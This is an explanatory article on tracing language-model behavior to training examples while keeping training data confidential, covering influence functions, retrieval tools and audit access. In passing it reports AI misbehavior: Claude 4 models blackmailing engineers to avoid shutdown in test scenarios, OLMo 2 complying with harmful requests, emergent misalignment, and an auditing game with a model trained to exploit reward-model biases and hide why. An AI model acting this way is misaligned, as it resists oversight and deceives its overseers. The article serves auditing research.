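# Explaining AI models by their training examples while keeping the data confidential

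## What are example-based explanations, and why is training data kept secret?

An example-based explanation uses examples from an AI model's training data to explain the model's output. Auditors, who check how models behave, can use such explanations to work out why a chatbot does something its developer never intended. But the examples may be confidential, and an explanation that shows them discloses them. Training data can include medical records, private conversations and licensed books, and a developer may not want competitors to see even an ordinary collection of web pages. Much of the research on the subject is therefore about how much an auditor can still learn when the data holder releases only scores, totals or edited examples.

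The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its OLMo language models. One of them, OLMo 2 7B, tended to refuse requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor, but tended to comply if the request also set a 50-word limit. The version from one training stage earlier refused with or without the limit. An auditor who notices this will ask which training documents taught the model to comply when given a limit.

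*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of AI models, traced the behavior to a training stage that used about 378,000 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response marked as preferred and one marked as rejected. In the pairs that Goodfire ranked as most responsible for it, the preferred response often complied with a harmful request and the rejected one declined. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, which suggests that many of them were mislabeled.

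The harmful answer in this story is called the query, meaning the output or behavior the auditor wants to explain. Goodfire's ranking is a form of training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a given behavior. Other methods include influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one example more or less weight, and retrieval, which searches the training data for text resembling the output.

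An explanation can score features of the input, training examples or components inside the model, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates these three kinds. The OLMo case has something of each. When Goodfire deleted the word limit from the prompt, the model refused again, so the limit was the part of the input that mattered. Goodfire also found a pattern in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes text. Adding this pattern to the earlier version of the model made that version comply as well. Both findings are useful and neither requires looking at a training document, but Ai2 would not have learned from either that its labels were backwards.

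### How a model takes in its data

A language model is a large formula whose behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OLMo 2 7B has about 7 billion of them. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicted. For a text z made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, and with θ standing for all the parameters, the usual loss is

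ℓ(θ, z) = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

so the loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if someone nudged that parameter. Training repeats one step a great many times: compute the gradient on a small batch of examples, then move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

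Nobody can look up where an answer came from in a finished model. As Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, each example slightly changes parameters that many other examples have also changed, and the parameters carry no link back to the data. Attribution methods have to reconstruct that link afterwards. Many use gradients, and others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity between two lists a and b is commonly measured by their cosine, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Goodfire's method used embeddings. It averaged the activations for each response, subtracted the rejected response's average from the preferred one's, and compared the result with the difference between the bad model's answers and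 the good model's.

Training runs in stages that differ enormously in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the amount of data used in each stage for the successor to the model above. The table shows the amounts for the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons before it answers.

| Stage | What the data looks like | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly web text and academic papers | About 5.9 trillion tokens |
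| Midtraining and long-document training | Selected math, code, questions and answers; long papers | About 150 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with answers to imitate | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, plus a way of scoring answers | About 100,000 prompts |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining data at 23.7 terabytes, roughly 130 times the 180 gigabytes used from supervised fine-tuning onward. Other pretraining sets are several times bigger, such as the 25 trillion tokens for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). A determined team could read a fair sample of the preference pairs, but the pretraining data is too large for anyone to read.

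Reinforcement learning differs from other kinds of training because the model writes most of the text it trains on. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An unwanted behavior may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from any document.

### Who wants the data hidden

Ai2 is unusual in publishing all this. Ai2 (2026) describes a later Goodfire investigation, this time of Olmo 3, in which the researchers again traced harmful answers to individual preference pairs and credited the public release of those pairs for making this possible. An auditor with only black-box access, who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, would have seen the harmful answers but had no preference pairs to trace them to.

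Even developers who let anyone download a model's parameters (an open-weight release) mostly leave the pretraining data undisclosed or only partly documented, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documents behind 41 releases, 27 of them open-weight releases with limited access to data and code. Of those 27, 23 disclosed the size of the pretraining data and five disclosed how the developer had acquired it. None broke the data down by subject in enough detail to meet the audit's standard. Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve with time. Meta's first Llama report listed named sources and the share of each, but the later Llama reports have no equivalent. The sample left out models whose parameters are secret, so these findings describe the relatively open developers.

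Some of this secrecy protects people who appear in the data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) gives the examples of a cancer detector that learns from chest X-rays and a loan model that learns from customers' finances. If a bank explained a refusal by showing the applicant the three most similar past customers, it would reveal three strangers' financial records. Scores alone can also help an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Removing names helps, but a rare illness in a small town may still identify the patient.

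Conversations with chatbots raise the same problem and a few more. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data includes 83,054 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. A commercial developer can hold far more, and users type in their medical worries, complaints about named colleagues and their employer's source code. Keeping these conversations secret protects the user, the colleague and the employer, and lets the developer keep any privacy promises it made.

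With trade secrets, the developer is the one who stands to lose from disclosure. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute the major developers' secrecy to economic and proprietary concerns. Often the valuable part is the recipe, meaning which sources the developer used, in what proportions, and how it filtered them. Removing every name from the documents does not protect the recipe, and reporting only totals may not either. A statement that a fifth of the code came from one supplier identifies no individual, but it may be just what a competitor wants to know.

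When training data is copyrighted, whom secrecy protects depends on how the developer got the material. If a publisher licensed its archive to the developer, secrecy protects the publisher, who could lose sales if explanations reprinted the articles for free. If the developer copied the archive without asking, secrecy protects the developer from the publisher, who then presses for disclosure. Ai2 avoided part of this problem in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data by dropping examples with non-commercial or unclear licenses.

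Finally, some training data is dangerous or offensive in itself. Data that trains a model to refuse things has to contain examples of what it should refuse. Goodfire summarized the worst OLMo pairs because the originals were so explicit, although it also linked to the originals, which were already public. If the data contained a working recipe for a nerve agent, neither a link nor a good summary would be safe to publish. The risk would be to the general public, and privacy tools do little to protect them. Differential privacy, for instance, guarantees that a released result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record, so it offers little protection if the recipe appears in a thousand records.

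The five parties are the developer, the auditor, the people in the data, the rights holders and the public. They overlap, since a developer often audits its own models and a novelist may be both a rights holder and a person in the data. They also want different things, so a safeguard that satisfies one may be worthless to another.

The confidentiality risk of an explanation depends on who receives it. A developer can show examples to a single auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, works on a locked-down machine and can expect to be sued for disclosing them. Publication has no such safeguards and cannot be undone. Showing the data only to such an auditor greatly reduces concerns about trade secrets, provided the auditor does not also work for a competitor. It does less to address concerns about personal data, because a patient may reasonably object to even one stranger reading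 their file. An auditor who can never tell the public anything is also of little use to the public, so some publication usually has to follow.

### What auditors want to know

How much of the data an auditor needs to see depends on the question. Five questions cover most of the ground:

1. Did the developer use this source?
2. Which source or training stage caused the behavior?
3. Is there a poisoned, mislabeled or malformed batch in the data?
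4. Did the developer train the behavior directly, or did it arise by generalization?
5. Would removing the data fix it?

A newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its archive needs to know only whether the developer did so, not how the model behaves. It will rarely find the answer in public documents, since only one of the 27 open-weight releases met Islam and Zaman's criterion for disclosing public datasets.

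Finding the training stage responsible for a behavior can be harder. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training that accidentally encouraged this behavior, poor generalization from other training after pretraining, and gaps in safety training that let the model fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They now think the gaps were mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training data was ordinary chat, whereas the tests let the model act using tools. This is a problem for example-based explanations, because a ranking of the training examples can't include missing ones.

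Bad batches of training data are the easiest case for an auditor, since a person can often tell what went wrong from a few examples. An attacker may have planted the batch ("poisoned" data), the examples may be mislabeled, as in OLMo 2, or the data may be something that should never have been included in training. *Where do LLM values come from* cites a finding by Anthropic that certain datasets caused Claude to make up details that came from fictional scenarios about misaligned AIs.

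It can be hard to separate direct training from generalization. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a series of ChatGPT models that kept mentioning goblins. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward for that personality favored answers with creature words, so OpenAI had unknowingly trained the habit directly. But goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting, where the reward never applied, and many examples with goblins then turned up in the fine-tuning data for a later model. The investigation also used user traffic, which an outside auditor would not normally see.

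Emergent misalignment is a more harmful form of generalization, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were misaligned. Retraining without the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, while retraining without the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranked examples and then retrained, and it too found that some bad examples do more damage than others. The rankings therefore reflected real differences between examples, but a model trained without the most harmful ones was still badly misaligned.

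Removing the examples that seem to cause a behavior does not always change it. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples. They used several attribution methods to find the examples behind habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid, then removed the top tenth and retrained. For most habits this worked no better than removing examples at random, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "feelings are valid". Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Their best guess is that earlier training had already put most of these habits into the model and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. The experiment was a small imitation of the real fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to full scale. The methods did work when Rosser and Lee knew where the bad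 data was. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into 6,000 harmless ones, and removing the 6,000 that an AI judge picked out reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to zero. An auditor who has found influential examples still has to remove them and retrain to learn whether that fixes anything, and whoever does this needs the data.

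## How is a model's behavior traced to training examples?

The most direct way to learn what a training example did is to train the model again without it and compare. Write L(query, θ) for the loss on the query when the model has parameters θ. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is then

effect of z = L(query, θ trained without z) − L(query, θ trained with z)

A positive effect means that removing z makes the query's text less likely, so training on z had made it more likely, and a negative effect means the opposite.

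Researchers rarely measure a training example's effect on a language model by retraining the model without it. Doing this for every example in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning stage would take about 2.3 million retrainings. Even that wouldn't be enough, because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different parameters and see the examples in a different order, and the resulting differences can be larger than the effect of one example.

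Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how bad this problem is by repeatedly training small image classifiers with and without each example. With 500 training images and random starting parameters, the average p-value for an example's effect was 0.69. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the example had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) When they fixed the starting parameters and varied only the order of the data, the average was still 0.49. A few pairs of training and test images showed a clear effect despite the noise, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. A typical web page is a much smaller share of a language model's training data than one image in 500, so its effect is presumably even fainter.

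An auditor can ask how training examples affect the output on average across many possible training runs, or how they affect the output of one specific model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates these two questions. For a specific model, it holds the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so any change in the output must come from the change in the data. This is closer to what an auditor of a deployed chatbot wants to know, but the developer must have recorded the training run in enough detail to repeat it.

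### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang revived it for modern machine learning in 2017. Suppose that training finds the parameters that minimize the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

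At the minimum the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is how the parameters move as z gains weight. Multiplying by the gradient of the query loss turns the movement into a change in that loss:

influence of z on the query = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

On the right, ∇L(z) is the example's gradient, which shows how its loss changes with each parameter. H is the curvature matrix, the second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives a larger parameter shift in directions where the curvature is low and a smaller one where it is high. The query's gradient, ∇L(query), then converts this shift into a change in the query's loss. Deleting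 an example lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in query loss is the influence times −1/n.

For example, a model with one parameter θ and loss ½(θ − x)² fits the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 best when θ is their mean, 4. The gradient for each point x is θ − x, so it is −1 for a query of 5 and −6 for the training example 10. The curvature H is 1, so the influence of the 10 on the query loss is −(−1)(1)(−6) = −6. Removing the 10 changes its weight by −1/4, so the estimated rise in query loss is (−1/4)(−6) = 1.5.

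| Deleted example | Its gradient | Estimated change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | −6 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

Deleting the 10 actually raises the query loss by 4.0, from 0.5 to 4.5, because θ falls to 2. The estimate is too low for two reasons. It predicts that θ falls only to 2.5, because it ignores that the total training loss has less curvature with three points than with four. It also treats the query loss as a straight line, but the loss gets steeper as θ moves away from 5. The formula is accurate for small changes in weight, and deleting one of only four examples is a large change.

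The estimates do put the examples in the right order, and the outlier has by far the largest influence. Outliers typically do, because an example that the model predicts badly has a large gradient. This helps an auditor find mislabeled data but makes ordinary answers harder to explain, since the same few outliers can top the list for many different queries. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) discusses a common remedy, which divides each score by a measure of the example's influence on itself and so returns fewer of these globally influential examples.

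Neural networks break some of the assumptions behind the derivation. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and H may have directions with no curvature or negative curvature, where the inverse becomes very large or doesn't exist. Practitioners therefore add a small constant λ to the diagonal of H and use (H + λI)⁻¹, a technique called damping. In the example above, λ = 1 would halve every estimate without changing their order. In a model with billions of parameters, damping can also change the order, because it affects the flattest directions most.

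### Making it work for language models

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead used an approximation called EK-FAC, and was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. EK-FAC replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients and never has negative curvature. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients passed back to it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to about 34 million.

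Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. They checked their estimates against a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, in which the finished model is trained a little further with a penalty for moving far from where it started. They studied only pretraining, and caution that their results concern why a response was in the model's initial repertoire, not why the final assistant gave it. An auditor who wants to know why a chatbot complied with a harmful request would usually need to examine the later training stages too.

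A cruder approach ignores the curvature. One training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size, and so changes the query loss by about −η∇L(query)·∇L(z). If the two gradients point the same way, training on z lowers the query loss. TracIn adds up these dot products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It can therefore detect an example that mattered early in training, but it works only if the checkpoints were kept.

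TRAK keeps a form of curvature correction but first multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which cuts millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products. It then applies the correction in this smaller space and averages over several trained models to reduce noise. TrackStar, a later method for large training sets, both compresses and rescales the gradients.

To build a datamodel, a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each one's output on the query, and fits a regression that predicts the output based on which examples were in the subset. An example's score is its weight in the regression. The method needs no gradients for individual examples and makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, but it takes a great many training runs. Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over every possible subset, would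 take even more.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the influence function exactly. It requires each training update to depend smoothly on the weights of the examples in its batch, so the developer may have to modify the training procedure first. MAGIC starts from the trained model's loss on the query and works backwards through the updates. At each step, it reloads the model's state and the batch, then calculates how each example's weight affected the query loss through that step. It also calculates how sensitive the loss is to the model's state before the update, and uses this result in the calculation for the preceding step. Adding up an example's effects across all steps gives the derivative of the query loss with respect to that example's weight. The method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

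For each query, MAGIC needs one backward pass through the training run, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on a small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one chip, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs barely grows. SOURCE is a compromise that splits training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

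*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries. An auditor who only needs the average over 500 prompts can therefore use a single pass, but getting a separate score for each prompt takes more. The paper's lower-compute method used 50 passes and predicted the results of retraining a small language model with a correlation of 0.39, whereas using all 500 passes gave 0.995.

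Another family of methods starts from the model's output and measures how training on it changes the model's loss on each training example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model, one slightly more likely to produce the output and one slightly less likely. The training examples whose loss differs most between the copies count as the most influential. Once the copies exist, the data holder only has to run each example through both, which is much easier than computing and storing its gradient.

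### Searching the data instead

Retrieval methods search the training data for text similar to the model's output, without measuring how training on that text affected the model. Embedding search returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the output's. Keyword ranking scores documents by the words they share with the output. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, less to each further repetition of a word, and less to matches in long documents.

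*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built at Ai2 that traces the outputs of the OLMo models by finding exact matches in trillions of openly published training tokens. It searches a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, the tool can find a phrase the way a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the part left to search. For 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data, this takes about 43 comparisons.

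*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how OLMoTrace matches a model's output to its training data. OLMoTrace first splits the output into tokens. From each token that begins a word, it finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data. It adjusts the ends so that no match cuts a word in half, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches included "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Finally, it uses BM25 to rank the source documents, with the most relevant first.

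Exact matching is fast and easy to verify, but also easy to defeat. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell roughly 30 to 45 points behind another search method, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that appear in many files.

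An exact match may also fall in a part of the output that the auditor doesn't care about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as it judged moral dilemmas. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision takes few words, so a small share is expected. Still, matching the model's stock phrases to text on the web would do little to help an auditor understand why it condemned one action and excused another.

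### What each method has to touch

The methods differ in what they take from the data holder, and this limits what the data holder can keep hidden.

| Method | Training text | Gradient of each example | Checkpoints | Curvature over the dataset | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, datamodels | For every retraining | No | No | No | No |
| EK-FAC | To compute gradients and curvature | Yes | Final | Yes | Optional |
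| TracIn | Once per checkpoint | Yes | Several | No | Optional |
| TRAK | Once per model | Yes, compressed | Final, from several models | Yes, in compressed form | Optional |
| SOURCE | Once per checkpoint | Yes | Several | Yes, for each segment | No |
| MAGIC | The whole run, in order | Yes, at every step | States from the whole run | Not separately | No |
| Reverse influence | To compute losses | Only squared and averaged | Final | Diagonal only | No |
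| Embedding search | Once | No | None, or final | No | Yes, of embeddings |
| BM25 | Once | No | None | No | Yes, of words |
| OLMoTrace | Kept permanently | No | None | No | Yes, of the full text |

All of these attribution methods need the training text at some point, but most don't require the auditor to see it. The data holder could compute gradients once, store them, and answer queries with lists of scores. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a free software library for attribution, supports this kind of gradient store. It also has a mode that runs through the training set and keeps only each example's score for queries chosen beforehand, without storing gradients. OLMoTrace, by contrast, must show the training text, because the text is its explanation.

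Missing checkpoints can rule out a method even when no data is withheld. Quirke and colleagues note that developers such as Meta release only the final parameters of their open-weight models. Outsiders can therefore apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied the case where the data is available but the model is not. They trained a substitute model on the same data, computed TRAK scores on it, and tested how well those scores predicted the behavior of retrained versions of the real model, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. When the real model was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a substitute GPT-2 scored 0.169 and a version with a third fewer parameters scored 0.165. When the real model was ResNet-9, an image classifier, a substitute of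 the same design scored 0.32 and a related model with 1.5% of the parameters scored 0.21.

A substitute with the wrong design, ResNet-18, did much worse, scoring only 0.10. It is more than twice the size of ResNet-9. Training the substitute to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference, so an auditor with black-box access can't get reliable attributions just by copying the model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the auditor needs to know the model's architecture family. But ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9, so knowing that a chatbot is a transformer, as nearly all are, may not be enough.

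Zhang and colleagues found that scores from GPT-2 before any fine-tuning predicted the effects of the fine-tuning data slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model did (0.18 against 0.16). Both numbers are low, so this is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model is unnecessary. They assume full access to the data throughout and argue that without it the task becomes closer to membership inference.

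### How accurate are the scores?

Those numbers are linear datamodeling scores, the standard measure of accuracy. To compute one, a researcher picks perhaps a few hundred random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and records each retrained model's loss on the query. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up the scores it gave the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded losses, averaged over queries.

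Quirke and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 queries. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. If predictions and results roughly follow a bell curve, an auditor guessing which of two retrained models has the higher loss on a query would be right about 60% of the time with EK-FAC and about 93% with MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom found a similar gap on a 2-billion-parameter model. When they removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing.

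Some of the older methods' poor showing comes from the test. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness in retraining drags the measured score towards zero. With R retrainings per subset,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ here is the variance due to random training divided by the variance due to the choice of data. For their image classifier λ was typically 3.43, so a test with one retraining per subset would report less than half of the true correlation, and one with five would report about 77% of it. For GPT-2 λ was only 0.39, and five retrainings lose about 4%. Averaging scores over several models helps too. EK-FAC with ten models scored 0.464 on GPT-2, which is respectable but nowhere near MAGIC.

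MAGIC's accuracy falls as the change to the data grows, for the same reason that the estimate for the 10 was too low in the worked example. On an image classifier, Chen and colleagues measured a score of 0.91 after removing 1% of the data and 0.78 after removing 5%. MAGIC's near-perfect scores also come from small models or fine-tuning runs, because checking its estimates requires retraining the model hundreds of times, which is impractical for a frontier model.

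The test can also miss joint effects, because it adds up individual scores and the effects of examples don't always add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a behavior that appears only if the data includes group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. With all four groups present, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Deleting groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behavior. An auditor who looked only at single deletions would wrongly conclude that the data didn't affect the behavior. This problem is likely to be common in language models because their training data is full of repetition.

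### Why similar text may not be the cause

A training example can resemble and support a model's answer even if removing it would make no difference. Thousands of web pages state that Paris is the capital of France, so deleting any one of them would not change a model's answer when asked for the capital. Examples can also influence a model's response to a query on a different subject. Goodfire's mislabeled preference pairs, for instance, taught OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests in general.

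Similarity can fail even at the more modest task of finding a document that contains the answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine language models on them. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or alter the facts needed to answer questions about it. They then asked the models these questions and tested whether various methods could trace each answer to its source.

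Li and colleagues tested eleven retrieval methods, and the best put a correct source among its top ten for 37.3% of answers. They picked the best method separately for each model and type of question, which favors retrieval. A scorer they trained to tell real sources from lookalikes reached 52.2%, with 77.2% on plainly worded questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones. Li and colleagues say a high rank is evidence that a source supports an answer but doesn't definitively show that the source caused it. They know which articles contain the answer, but they didn't retrain the models without those articles.

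Gradient methods are meant to measure cause, but they can be worse than keyword search at finding sources. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. When one document taught each fact, the gradient method TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents taught each fact, it recovered under 10%, and EK-FAC, another gradient method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's recovery almost to zero. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout, largely because each made-up function had a unique name to search for. Keyword search would lack this advantage for a behavior like flattery, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

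Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to two design choices. The first is averaging over every token in a document, which dilutes the signal from the few that state the fact. The second is the usual loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of this loss is (1 − p) times that of an alternative, the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token that the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under the alternative, although it may be the token that taught the fact. Switching to the alternative loss and keeping only each document's top-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Changing the loss also improved results on a separate benchmark that checks attributions by retraining, which is more convincing than a gain in finding matching documents alone.

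Berdoz and colleagues compared keyword search (BM25) with gradient methods on facts and on writing style. Their main test trains the model for one step on the top-ranked examples and measures how much the probability of the original output changes. For sentences about Wikipedia subjects, BM25's top-ranked example changed the probability most. For passages in the style of old novels, their reverse method did much better than BM25, especially with many examples. The one-step test favors keyword search, because training on a near-copy of a sentence changes that sentence's probability whether or not the model originally learned from it. In a fairer test, they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained from scratch. Removing the examples their own method chose had the largest effect, but they tried this on only four outputs.

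### How far the methods disagree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents each time. Rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the methods are not all rough measurements of the same thing.

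Another test measured how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other more than 65% of the time. The pattern held for models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

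Schoenegger and Roth looked at individual cases and found that BM25 often matched documents because they shared boilerplate instructions. Gradients and embeddings tended to group examples by the kind of response, sometimes oddly, as when refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Either kind of match might be a fair answer to some question about the data. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to test which family of methods was more accurate, and the low scores for approximate gradient methods are a reason not to assume that gradients are.

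This disagreement is a practical problem for audits. A developer accused of training on a publisher's archive could try several methods and report the one that ranks the archive lowest, while the publisher could report the one that ranks it highest. Schoenegger and Roth raise this risk. The simplest protection is for both sides to agree on a method before anyone sees a ranking.

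## What does access to training data add to an audit?

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had little more than black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little. Nobody can try every possible input, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and misses rare failures such as hidden triggers. The auditor also can't study the model separately from any filters around it. And a developer that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Some developers disagree. The paper cites Google's claim, made in 2021 while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code.

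Casper and colleagues divide access beyond black-box into two kinds. White-box access covers the model's parameters, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including the training data. An auditor can have either without the other, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. That paper defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access could be both necessary and insufficient. Measuring how much the training data adds requires running the same audit with and without it.

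### The auditing game

Anthropic came close to doing this in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game in which one group of researchers trained a model with a secret flaw and four teams tried to find it.

The flaw concerned reward models, which developers train to imitate human judgments and then use to score answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models make mistakes, and a model with information about those mistakes could exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. According to two of them, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and lower scores to answers that tell the user to see a doctor. An AI then generated fake news articles, company memos and paper abstracts about the biases, attributing their discovery to a fictional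 Oxford study.

Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the fake documents. They then fine-tuned it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal why. The model also exploited the other five, although the fine-tuning had not rewarded this, and it exploited new biases that it had read about only in its prompt. When the researchers repeated the training without the fake documents, the model showed this behavior much less, so the documents were a cause of it.

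The auditors knew none of this. They had about a day to explore the model freely, then about two days to explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself. This habit was one of the five biases left out of the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

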